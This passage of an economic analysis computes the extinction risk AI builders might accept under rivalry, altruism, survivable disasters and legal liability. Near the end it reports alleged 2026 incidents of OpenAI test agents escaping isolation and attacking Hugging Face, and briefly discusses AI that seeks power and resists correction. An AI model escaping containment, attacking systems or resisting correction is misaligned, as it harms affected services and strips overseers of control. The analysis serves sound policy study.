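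The forum post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* estimates the risk above which mutual restraint becomes stable. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. For the large-prize builder, though, winning adds nine present lives and dying loses one, so the threshold is 90%. This is the same as the builder's original private threshold because, if the rival is sure to pause, the builder is again choosing between building and a world in which nobody builds.

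For two identical builders who run the same risk and have an even chance of winning, the break-even formula gives three zones.

| What the builders want | Two modest-prize builders | Two large-prize builders |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer a race to a joint pause | Below 23% | Below 82% |
| Both prefer a joint pause, but each would break it | 23% to 33% | 82% to 90% |
| Each would pause if sure that the other would | Above 33% | Above 90% |

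Only the middle row is a real prisoner's dilemma, and it covers a narrow range of risk. At lower risks, the builders would go ahead even without competition, because they like the gamble. The average person would want both builders to stop at any risk above 9%.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. If they meant it and their motives were purely selfish, they would be in one of the lower two rows.

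*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which opens with that exchange, examines what it would take for two firms to stop. In its model, a firm keeps going, whatever its rival does, as long as the percentage increase in its profits from further development exceeds the added risk of disaster. If profits grow by 20% a year and the yearly risk is 10%, the firm continues. If the risk is 30%, it would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop in time. When they find out slowly enough, one possible outcome is that neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If the firms trust each other too little, that is the only outcome. Better monitoring can also backfire for a while, because it tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

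### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, and the risk of doom rises. Once the market passes a critical size, the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda gives essentially the same explanation as Tan. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether it was in the market or not, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

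In a market below the critical size, giving every firm more to spend can reduce the risk of doom, because firms that value the outcome use part of the money to protect it. Above that size, more money makes the race more dangerous. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with only a few firms.

Not every model predicts that more competitors make matters worse. In Polborn (2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines how much risk the group can end up taking.

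*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition harms the competing labs themselves. In its model, three labs racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' own combined payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4%. So even labs that gave no weight to the rest of humanity would choose to go far more slowly if they could bind one another to such a rule.

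The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the labs would choose to race. The numbers therefore illustrate how large the gap can be between what builders choose separately and what they would choose together, but they are not a forecast. In the same model, labs slow to the coordinated pace if each publishes its discoveries immediately, because none can get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and publishing also helps foreign rivals.

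Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects them to race as fast as before, since each still gains as much from speeding up.

### The cost of losing the lead

A rival also makes waiting more expensive. Binder's waiting rule put the launch point at a risk of m / (m + λ), where m is the yearly chance of dying and λ the yearly cut in risk. If the builder also has a yearly chance h of losing the lead, the launch point rises towards

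(m + h) / (m + h + λ)

With m at 1% and λ at 10%, a 20% yearly chance of losing the lead raises the launch point from a 9% risk to a 68% risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, it takes about twenty years to drop from 68% to 9%, so fear of being overtaken can eliminate about two decades of safety work.

But 68% is an upper limit, because it is calculated as if being overtaken were as bad as dying. A builder who loses the lead may well survive and live in a world where the rival's AI succeeded. If the rival would launch at once and at the same risk, a builder who is overtaken loses only the difference between Uₛ and Uᵣ, and h shrinks in proportion.

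| Person | Launch point with a 20% yearly chance of losing the lead |
|---|---|
| Average person | 9% |
| Rich builder who would lose 30% of consumption (γ = 1) | 13% |
| Modest-prize builder | 39% |
| Large-prize builder | 65% |

The average person has no lead to lose, so their launch point stays at 9%. The size of the prize affects the launch point only when there is a rival, and most of the asymmetry returns with that effect. Binder's rule leaves out the value of life before the launch, so all these figures are somewhat too high, particularly for the modest-prize builder, whose present life is worth two-thirds of the prize.

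The result depends heavily on h, which builders can only guess. If monitoring showed that every rival was years behind, h would be close to zero and the leader could wait. Tan makes the same point but warns that a laggard who sees that the leader is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first.

### Testing the excuse

Builders have an interest in believing that their rivals "would do it anyway." The rival formula applies only if the rival is willing to build, able to succeed, and unaffected by what this builder does.

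A builder who isn't sure whether a rival would build should weight each possibility by its probability. Suppose the rival's AI would carry a 50% risk of extinction. The modest-prize builder's threshold is then 63% if the rival would certainly build, 48% if there's an even chance that it would, and the original 33% if it wouldn't.

Some rivals may be holding back. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can produce a race to the bottom, but can also make firms delay so that they can learn from another firm's experiment. A builder who goes first because it is sure the others will build anyway might be running the experiment they were waiting for.

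Rivals may also react to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that when one firm credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model they slow down only partly, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Both results contradict the claim that stopping would change nothing, though Gan's gives a single builder less reason to stop.

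An extra builder usually joins the race without replacing anyone. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, compared two assumptions about how the risks combine. If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, a newcomer as careful as the others adds no direct risk. If every developer can cause one independently, a newcomer raises the total risk. For example, if a rival and a newcomer each have a 20% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 36%.

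For a modest-prize builder with an even chance of winning, this difference determines whether to join. Staying out is worth 0.8 × 1.1, or 0.88 present lives. If only the winner's AI is dangerous, joining is worth 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04, so the builder joins. If both are dangerous, joining is worth 0.64 × 1.3, or 0.83, so the builder should stay out for purely selfish reasons. The large-prize builder joins either way, and in the second case adds an expected 1.28 billion deaths.

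This calculation leaves out the newcomer's effect on the rival. If the rival responds by cutting corners, its own 20% also rises. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence for this. A newcomer who pulls ahead may therefore make the rival as reckless as the newcomer had assumed it already was.

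## Builders who care about other people

The builders in the calculations so far don't care whether anybody else lives. Real builders have families, friends and views about what is good for the world, and some have promised to give away most of their fortunes. The altruistic weight, a, is how much a builder counts a stranger's gain or loss as a fraction of their own, and even a tiny weight can change the decision.

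### A small weight on 8 billion people

Let G be what success adds to the builder's own life and g what it adds to the average person's, both in present lives. If nobody builds, the builder has their own life plus the lives of N other people at weight a, which comes to 1 + aN. Success adds G + aNg, and extinction leaves nothing. The break-even probability is then

p* = (G + aNg) / (G + aNg + 1 + aN)

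When a is zero, this is the original formula. The break-even odds of extinction against survival are G + aNg to 1 + aN. This ratio is a weighted average of the builder's gain, G, and each other person's gain, g.

In the table below, G is 9 for the large-prize builder and 0.5 for the modest-prize builder, g is 0.1, and N is 8 billion.

| Weight on each stranger | Worth of all strangers together, in the builder's own lives | Large-prize builder | Modest-prize builder |
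|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 90% | 33% |
| One ten-billionth | 0.8 | 83% | 24% |
| One billionth | 8 | 52% | 13% |
| One hundred-millionth | 80 | 17% | 9.5% |
| One ten-millionth | 800 | 10% | 9.1% |

A builder who gives a stranger's life one billionth the weight of their own is hardly altruistic. They would let 999 million strangers die to save their own life, and would ignore a product defect certain to kill a thousand customers. But extinction kills 8 billion strangers at once, and together those deaths matter as much to the builder as the loss of eight lives like their own. This lowers the large-prize builder's threshold from 90% to 52%. As the weight rises, both builders' thresholds approach the social threshold of 9%.

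Willingness to die for humanity is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. A large-prize builder who would only just give up their own life to save everyone else's (aN = 1) should still accept an 82% risk of extinction. Their willingness to die implies only that they value the rest of humanity at least as much as their own life, and they value the prize at nine times their own life.

### When altruism makes a builder bolder

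Altruism moves the builder's threshold towards the one that suits everyone else, which may be higher than the builder's own. Suppose the builder expects AI to end disease and poverty, making everyone else's life four times as valuable as it is now, so that g is 3. At a weight of one billionth, the modest-prize builder's threshold rises from 33% to 73%, while the large-prize builder's falls from 90% to 79%. With more altruism, both approach 75%, the threshold that suits everyone else.

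A builder who is already very rich may have little reason to build except altruism. With γ at 2, someone who consumes 1,000 times the US average should accept at most a 0.013% risk of death in exchange for consuming ten times as much. If the same person gives each stranger one billionth of the weight they give themselves, and expects success to improve strangers' lives by a tenth, the acceptable risk rises to about 8%. Bostrom cites the 170,000 people who die every day in favour of building superintelligence, and those deaths give an altruistic builder a reason to hurry that is unrelated to money.

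An altruistic builder also has to estimate how much other people would value the gains, and may assume they share the builder's own preferences. *The Economics of p(doom)* raises the possibility that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will decide for everyone, and suggests that their careers and public appearances indicate exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. In the paper's model, if AI raises growth to 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3%, the planner accepts a 45% risk of immediate extinction when γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 1, but only about 0.28% when it is 1.5. A builder could therefore weigh everyone's welfare equally and still take a far bigger gamble than other people would want.

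The gap is probably exaggerated. The paper's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, so at a γ of 1.5 their utility is already very close to its ceiling. Jones's calibration, based on what Americans pay to avoid small risks of death, leaves more room for utility to rise.

### People not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all future generations. Adding them to N doesn't lower the threshold below 9% if they too would gain a tenth of a life from building now. The threshold falls below 9% if they would gain less than people alive today, as they might if the alternative is a later and safer launch. Somebody born in 2150 would then have the benefits of AI whether it launched now or later, but would never exist if a launch today caused extinction.

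The next table shows the extreme case, in which people not yet born gain nothing from an early launch. Each generation has 8 billion people.

| Who counts | Large-prize builder with a weight of one billionth | Someone who counts everyone equally |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 52% | 9% |
| One future generation as well | 37% | 5% |
| A hundred future generations as well | 1.2% | 0.1% |

Replies to *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* argue that the real divide is over how much weight people give the distant future, rather than whether they are selfish or altruistic. They also argue that forecasts more than about 20 years ahead are so poor that planners should count one future generation at most. Poor forecasts are a good reason to distrust detailed plans for 2200 but a weaker reason to ignore extinction, because we know without a forecast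 that extinction now would leave no people in 2200.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made the best-known argument for putting safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying their settlement by a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction loses all of them. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, even though he estimated that every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. That figure comes from his estimate that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10 trillion stars, and from the assumption that each could support 10 billion people.

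The figure is very different for an altruist who counts only people now alive. One percentage point of extinction risk is 80 million expected deaths, about as many people as die of ordinary causes in 15 months. If success would end those deaths, this altruist should wait no more than about 15 months to reduce the risk by one point. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with this view has to balance the risk of extinction against the risk that people die of old age before the benefits arrive.

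The 10-million-year figure also depends on humanity being safe while it waits. On Bostrom's reasoning, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the future. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about one in 100 million, which takes about 160 years from a starting risk of 10%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* allows for other causes of extinction and puts the launch point at an AI risk of about 1%, which would come after only about 23 years. If those other dangers never fade and only superintelligence can remove them, extinction is eventually certain without a launch, so humanity should launch at some point however dangerous AI remains.

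Jones found that giving the future more weight can make a planner either more cautious or much bolder. The cutoffs below are for γ = 2 and an AI that immediately makes consumption infinite.

| Effect of AI | Standard weight on the future | More weight on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Infinite consumption and half the yearly death rate | 30% | 91% |

In the first row, AI mostly brings forward gains that ordinary growth would deliver anyway. A patient planner cares less about getting them sooner and more about losing everything that follows.

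In the second row, AI also leaves more people alive in every later year. The patient planner's discount rate, which includes the death rate, is 0.55% a year without AI. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces it to 0.05%. That makes the future about 11 times as valuable, which justifies a risk of up to about 91%. The cutoff is the same when γ is 3.

Part of this result comes from population growth. The birth rate stays the same in the model, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. Jones also considers a world in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Without discounting, the planner then accepts a risk of up to 50%.

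Jones and Bostrom reach such different conclusions largely because Jones's planner must choose between launching now and never launching. If the planner in the 91% case faces a 50% risk, launching is much better than giving up AI forever. But if fifty years of safety work would bring the risk below about 37%, the planner should wait. Jones agrees that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. So an altruistic builder who cites future generations' welfare as a reason to launch now must explain why those generations couldn't get the same benefits from a later launch.

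### What giving reveals

Governments appear to care very little about foreigners. Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki calculated in *Why World Redistribution Fails* that US foreign aid implies a weight on a foreigner's welfare as low as 1/2,000 of an American's. That figure reflects both how much the country cares and how much aid it expects to be wasted. If the government expects nine-tenths to be wasted, the underlying weight is 1/200.

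A builder who valued each stranger's life at 1/2,000 of their own, which is close to indifference in most contexts, would still value the rest of humanity at 4 million of their own lives and have the same 9% threshold as everyone else. The 1/2,000 estimate compares foreigners with Americans, and a builder may care little about either. But even a large-prize builder who valued each of 340 million Americans at one millionth of their own life, and foreigners at zero, would have a threshold of 11%.

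These low thresholds depend on the builder multiplying a small concern for each person by an enormous number of people, but hardly anyone's concern grows in proportion to the number of people. Someone may care deeply about one sick child and only a few times as much about humanity as a whole. The professional in the AI Impacts example valued humanity's future at less than ten careers. For a builder like that, aN might be below 10 even if they would give generously to any stranger they met. So a builder's donations to individual strangers don't show how they would weigh extinction.

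The Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is more direct evidence, though they can revoke it. The strength of this evidence depends on γ. At the December 3 share price, honouring the pledge would reduce what a founder could comfortably consume from about 5,000 times the US average to 1,000 times. That sacrifice is equivalent to accepting an 11% risk of death if utility is logarithmic (γ = 1), but only about a 0.01% risk if γ is 2.

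The implied concern for strangers varies just as much. Suppose a founder gives only to help others, and the last dollar given goes to someone who lives on $1,000 a year. With logarithmic utility, the founder must value that person's welfare at least 1/40,000 as much as their own. If γ is 2, the weight could be as low as 1/1,600,000,000, which would leave a large-prize builder's threshold at 61%.

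The pledge makes it harder to believe that the founders are risking their lives for money. If money still matters a lot to them, giving it away is a real sacrifice, and if it doesn't, they have little reason to risk death for more. But they keep their power and improve their reputations, so the pledge is much weaker evidence about whether they are motivated by power or reputation.

### Family

A builder may value the lives of a few relatives as highly as their own. If three such relatives would gain only as much from success as the average person, a large-prize builder's threshold falls from 90% to 70%, and a modest-prize builder's falls from 33% to 17%. But relatives usually share in the fortune. If they would gain as much as the builder, the thresholds don't change, because each relative faces the same gamble as the builder.

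Ordinary risks to a builder's life are different, because the family normally survives. *The Economics of p(doom)* argues on evolutionary grounds that people can partly insure against their own deaths by having children, so they may accept a higher chance of their own death than of everyone's. A parent might risk death on an expedition to win fame or provide for their children, but refuse the same risk if it also applied to the children. Carlsmith's examples of people who risked their lives for glory or discovery are therefore weaker evidence about extinction than they appear.

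### Mistaking self-interest for the common good

An altruistic builder has to estimate how much AI would help everybody else, and has a personal interest in a high estimate. Suppose the large-prize builder values each stranger's life at one hundred-millionth of their own. If success would improve other people's lives by a tenth, the highest extinction risk this builder would accept is 17%. If they persuade themself that success would double the value of those lives, it rises to 52%, the same as for a builder who judges the benefits correctly but cares one-tenth as much about strangers. Underestimating the risk of extinction has a similar effect, and a builder can make either mistake without being dishonest.

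Häggström worries about motivated reasoning in the case of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He thinks glory and ambition probably motivate Amodei more than commercial incentives do, and warns that high intelligence does not reliably protect against such reasoning. In the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei dismisses some arguments for AI catastrophe as too theoretical, citing his long experience with the messiness of real AI systems. Häggström replies that if this experience gives good grounds for optimism, Amodei should explain his reasoning to the public in detail.

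That request is reasonable whatever Amodei's motives are. Häggström's evidence about those motives is weaker. He relies heavily on the essay's stirring final paragraph. He thinks Amodei casts himself there as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future, but a sincere altruist could also have written that paragraph.

Amodei's writing also contains evidence that he is sincere. His earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade, which would benefit far more people than just Anthropic's shareholders. *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses misaligned AI, misuse, concentrated power and lost jobs at length, and Häggström commends Amodei for speaking openly about the risks. Such warnings could frighten customers and invite regulation, although they also advertise how powerful the company expects its products to become.

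A builder's attitude to rivals is a better test of altruism than their stated reasons for building. Someone who cares only about the common good should let a competitor win if the competitor's AI is even slightly safer and would do people as much good. A selfish builder who stands to win a large prize would accept a cut of up to 89% in humanity's chance of survival to avoid losing the race. If that builder gave each stranger one billionth of the weight they give themselves, the largest cut they would accept is 47%, and at one hundred-millionth it is 9%.

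## Disasters that people survive

Advanced AI could go badly wrong without killing everyone. It might help a terrorist start an epidemic that kills a million people, or shut down a country's banks and hospitals for weeks. Courts, customers and newspapers would survive such a disaster, and they can single out the person responsible. A builder who barely worries about a shared extinction might still worry a great deal about bankruptcy, disgrace or prison.

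### A third outcome in the formula

Suppose building has a probability d of ending in a survivable disaster, after which the chooser's life is worth Uᴅ. Success then has a probability of 1 − p − d, and building is the better choice when

(1 − p − d) × Uₛ + d × Uᴅ > U₀

The break-even probability of extinction becomes

p* = 1 − d − (U₀ − d × Uᴅ) / Uₛ

The table below sets d at 20%.

| Person | No disaster possible | Disaster leaves them unharmed (Uᴅ = 1) | Disaster halves the value of their life (0.5) | Disaster ruins them (0.2) |
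|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 9% | 7% | Refuse at any risk | Refuse at any risk |
| Modest-prize builder | 33% | 27% | 20% | 16% |
| Large-prize builder | 90% | 72% | 71% | 70% |

Even if extinction is impossible, an average person should refuse the gamble if a disaster would take away half of what makes their life worth living. A 20% chance of losing half a life is an expected loss of 0.1 lives, which is more than the expected gain of 0.08 from an 80% chance of gaining a tenth of a life.

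The large-prize builder's threshold falls from 90% to 72% even if the disaster does the builder no harm, because the disaster happens instead of success. If the disaster also ruins the builder, the threshold falls by less than two further points. In general, ruin lowers the threshold by a further d × (1 − Uᴅ) / Uₛ, so the same punishment deters a builder less when the prize is bigger. With no risk of extinction, the modest-prize builder should refuse if the chance of ruin is above 38%, but the large-prize builder should refuse only if it is above 92%.

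A d of 20% isn't extreme compared with expert estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments add no new safeguards. The figure for AI with dangerous capabilities was 21.5%. But a financial loss of just over $100 billion, about $12.50 for each person alive, counted as a catastrophe, so many of these catastrophes would leave the average person's Uᴅ close to 1.

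### What only the builder stands to lose

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how expensive a survivable disaster can be for a company. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. US regulators grounded the model for 20 months, and Boeing's direct costs, including compensation to airlines and idle production, came to roughly $20 billion. Its 2021 settlement with US prosecutors included a criminal fine of $243.6 million, about 1% of those direct costs. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job but left with stock and pension benefits worth about $62 million.

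An AI company might not suffer as large a market penalty as Boeing did. Airlines were Boeing's customers, so they could demand compensation and buy from Airbus instead. The victims of an AI-assisted epidemic or cyberattack may never have bought anything from the company responsible, in which case they can't switch to a competitor.

A founder can also go to prison. In 2024 a judge sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a former multibillionaire, to 25 years for fraud. But prosecutors would probably find it harder to convict an AI builder who had publicly warned about the danger and then misjudged it. Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that its models could go rogue and endanger humanity, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Such a warning gives the company some protection against claims by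 investors that it hid the risk, but not against claims by the people harmed.

Ruin deters a builder much more when the builder is already rich and wants only more consumption. An example is a builder with logarithmic utility who consumes 1,000 times the US average, hopes to reach 10,000 times, and faces a 20% chance of disaster.

| What the disaster leaves the builder | Break-even probability of extinction |
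|---|---|
| Everything they have now | 12% |
| $280 million, the amount each Anthropic founder raised in the November share offering | 10% |
| An average American's consumption | 3% |

The middle row assumes that the builder spends 3% of the money a year and ignores tax. If γ is 2, this builder should not go ahead when the chance of falling to average consumption is above about 1 in 1,100, even if there is no risk of extinction, because the builder has a lot to lose and little to gain.

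The middle row also shows how selling shares early protects a builder. A disaster can make the unsold shares worthless, but the builder normally keeps the money from earlier sales, because the law limits shareholders' losses to what they have invested in the company.

### What the 2026 incidents have cost

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over two and a half days, and that OpenAI noticed only after Hugging Face contacted it. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. Four of them involved financial,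 medical or government data, and the company took months to discover or disclose two that it rated "critical", as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, asking a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards. At least eight other states were already suing over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. No court has yet ruled on California's allegations.

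The state also wants $2,500 for each violation it proves, and says the agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). If every action counted as a violation, the penalty would be $44 million, or about eight hours of OpenAI's revenue. If a court counted misled customers instead, the penalty could be much higher. For a million customers, it would be $2.5 billion, or about 18 days of revenue.

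OpenAI may not lose much by giving up profits either, since it has been losing money. The court order could matter more. If a judge made OpenAI test its models more slowly while its rivals carried on, the company might lose its lead, which is worth far more to a builder than $44 million.

Fines under the new state laws on advanced AI are smaller still. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois under which large developers must meet transparency, safety and reporting duties. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same limit for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calls the three states' enforcement rules nearly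 identical.

An Anthropic founder who owns 1.4% of the company would bear about $14,000 of a $1 million fine. Compared with a stake worth $29 billion, that is like someone with $100,000 losing five cents. Altman, who received no shares in OpenAI's restructuring, would lose even less. The fines can't deter anyone this rich, but these laws may still be useful because they force companies to reveal problems that customers, courts and voters can act on.

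A federal inquiry may be harder to ignore. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026) and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and could change how it designs its models. Executives who testify are also personally at risk, because lying under oath is a crime.

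### Harm larger than anyone can pay for

Courts can order a company to pay for the harm it causes, but they can't collect more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out that someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm acts as though the harm were only $30,000, because they can't lose more than that. An electricity company with $100 million may likewise build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

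Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay only $10 billion. A safety measure that costs $7 billion and halves the risk would save the public $50 billion in expected harm but save the company only $5 billion, so a selfish company would skip it.

Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would accept the $7 billion measure as proper care, taking it frees the company from the entire $10 billion, so it pays for the measure. This requires courts to know what proper care is, which is hard when the companies themselves don't fully understand their models.

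A trillion-dollar valuation also overstates what victims could collect, because most of it reflects expected future profits, which a disaster could quickly wipe out.

Shavell considered several remedies:

- Courts can make the owners pay when the company can't. For AI founders this would raise little money, because most of their wealth is in the same shares. It would frighten them much more than it would compensate anybody, since it could take the $280 million as well.
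- Governments can require companies to hold a minimum amount of money. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warned that this can shut out poorer firms undesirably. In AI, it would favour giants such as Google.
- Governments can regulate safety directly. This works however little money a company has, but only if the regulator knows what to require.
- Courts can send people to prison, which is costly for society but can deter people whose money can't cover the harm.

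Shavell's other remedy is compulsory insurance. It makes the company pay for the whole risk through its premiums, and encourages care if the insurer can see how careful the company is. But insurers are reluctant to cover AI. OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that the figure is disputed. EconoFact attributes the reluctance partly to a lack of reliable data on past losses. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic plan to use investor funds to settle multibillion dollar lawsuits* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon as saying that insurers can't afford a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". One faulty model could harm thousands of customers on the same day, so an insurer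 would face all the claims together.

OpenAI has considered insuring itself by setting aside money from investors. That could help the company survive a lawsuit, but it would give victims no more than they could already claim from the company.

In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill under which developers with a published safety plan would not have been liable for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for more than $1 billion of property damage, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). A month later OpenAI told the state senate that it didn't support the liability shield (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). A company as large as OpenAI could pay for $1 billion of damage, so the bill would have weakened liability in cases where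 the threat of having to pay can still deter a developer.

### Making companies pay for near misses

Nobody can sue after an extinction, and after a big enough disaster there may be nobody able to pay. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) therefore proposes two changes to US law to make companies pay for these risks earlier, when something smaller goes wrong. AI companies would be liable for certain harms even if nobody could prove carelessness. Courts could also add punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's own losses) when the harm is linked to a much larger risk that no company could pay for.

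Weil's formula for a victim's punitive damages is

N × (C / T) × E

where

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate,
- C is the victim's own loss,
- T is the total loss the company could expect to compensate, and
- E is how much the precautions against this kind of accident would also reduce the larger risk, relative to the average accident.

If N is $100 billion, T is $1 billion and E is 1, a victim who loses $50 million receives $5 billion in punitive damages. If the precautions would do only a tenth as much as average to prevent a catastrophe, E is 0.1 and the victim receives $500 million.

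The Hugging Face attack is the kind of accident Weil has in mind. It did limited damage, and the better containment that would have prevented it would also reduce the chance of losing control of a more dangerous system.

In the three-outcome formula, the proposal would make a near miss ruin the builder instead of leaving it unharmed. With a 20% chance of a near miss, the threshold falls from 27% to 16% for the modest-prize builder and from 72% to 70% for the large-prize builder.

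The proposal doesn't fully escape the judgment-proof problem, because a company can't pay more than it has in punitive damages either. At $10 million per life, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, so a 1% risk carries an expected harm of $800 trillion, about seven years of world output. A company worth $1 trillion could pay the full charge only for a risk of up to 1 in 80,000. Any higher risk would bankrupt it, so the law would punish a 1% risk and a 10% risk equally.

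Current law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based such damages on harm that might have happened but didn't. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make these changes. A new law would also let companies know their liability before the first accident.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that such damages may violate the constitutional right to due process. Trout also expects juries' estimates of the larger risk to vary wildly. If so, companies might gain more from spending on good lawyers than on safety work. In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil concedes that it would be very hard to estimate the risk of disasters that never happened.

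Companies might also learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. The formula offers some protection against this, because if a company halves its ordinary accidents but leaves N unchanged, T also halves and the damages for each remaining accident double. But if the company prevents every small accident, no one has a case to bring. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that the method fails for dangers that give no warning, and adds that strict rules in one country might drive AI companies to another. One reader of Weil's original proposal worried that an AI company could gain control of the future before a complicated lawsuit ended.

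Trout would rather charge companies before anything goes wrong. Each developer would pay the government a fee for every large training run, based on how dangerous experts think the run is. The experts would include the developers, who have an obvious reason to play down the danger. To counter this, the scheme rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted, a method that encourages honesty if most other people are honest. The scheme could also ignore a developer's estimate when setting that developer's fee.

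Like Tan's proposed advance payment, the fee doesn't depend on anyone surviving to collect it. It also doesn't require a warning accident. But Trout points out that governments couldn't pay damages for extinction either. For that risk, the scheme can tax danger but can't insure anyone.

### Staying alive but losing control

AI could also take power from people permanently without killing them. Carlsmith contrasts this with a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown, where the damage is passive. Radioactive material spreads, but it doesn't try to avoid the people cleaning it up. A capable AI seeking power might resist correction. If the courts had lost their authority too, they couldn't hold the builder to account.

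A builder has more power to lose than most people. Suppose everyone keeps a comfortable life, but no human has any say over important decisions. The average person, who has little say now, might value that life at 0.9, while a builder who enjoys running a powerful company might value it at 0.5. If the only possible outcomes are success and this loss of control, the earlier formula for a delayed extinction applies, so the break-even probability is the gain from success divided by the difference in value between success and losing control. This is 0.1/0.2 for the average person and 0.5/1 for the modest-prize builder. Both equal 50%, so the asymmetry between them disappears. The large-prize builder still accepts a risk of up to 95%.

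The builder's 0.5 should reflect only power they already have. The power they hoped to gain is part of Uₛ, and the formula already includes its loss when success doesn't happen. An AI in control might treat people badly, and then the average person would have much more to lose than in this example.

### AI that obeys a few owners

A builder who fears extinction or losing control has a selfish reason to make AI obedient. But an AI that obeys its owners completely could let them dominate everyone else, because they might no longer need workers, soldiers or voters to cooperate. This would be an especially rewarding success for the owners, even though it would be a disaster for other people.

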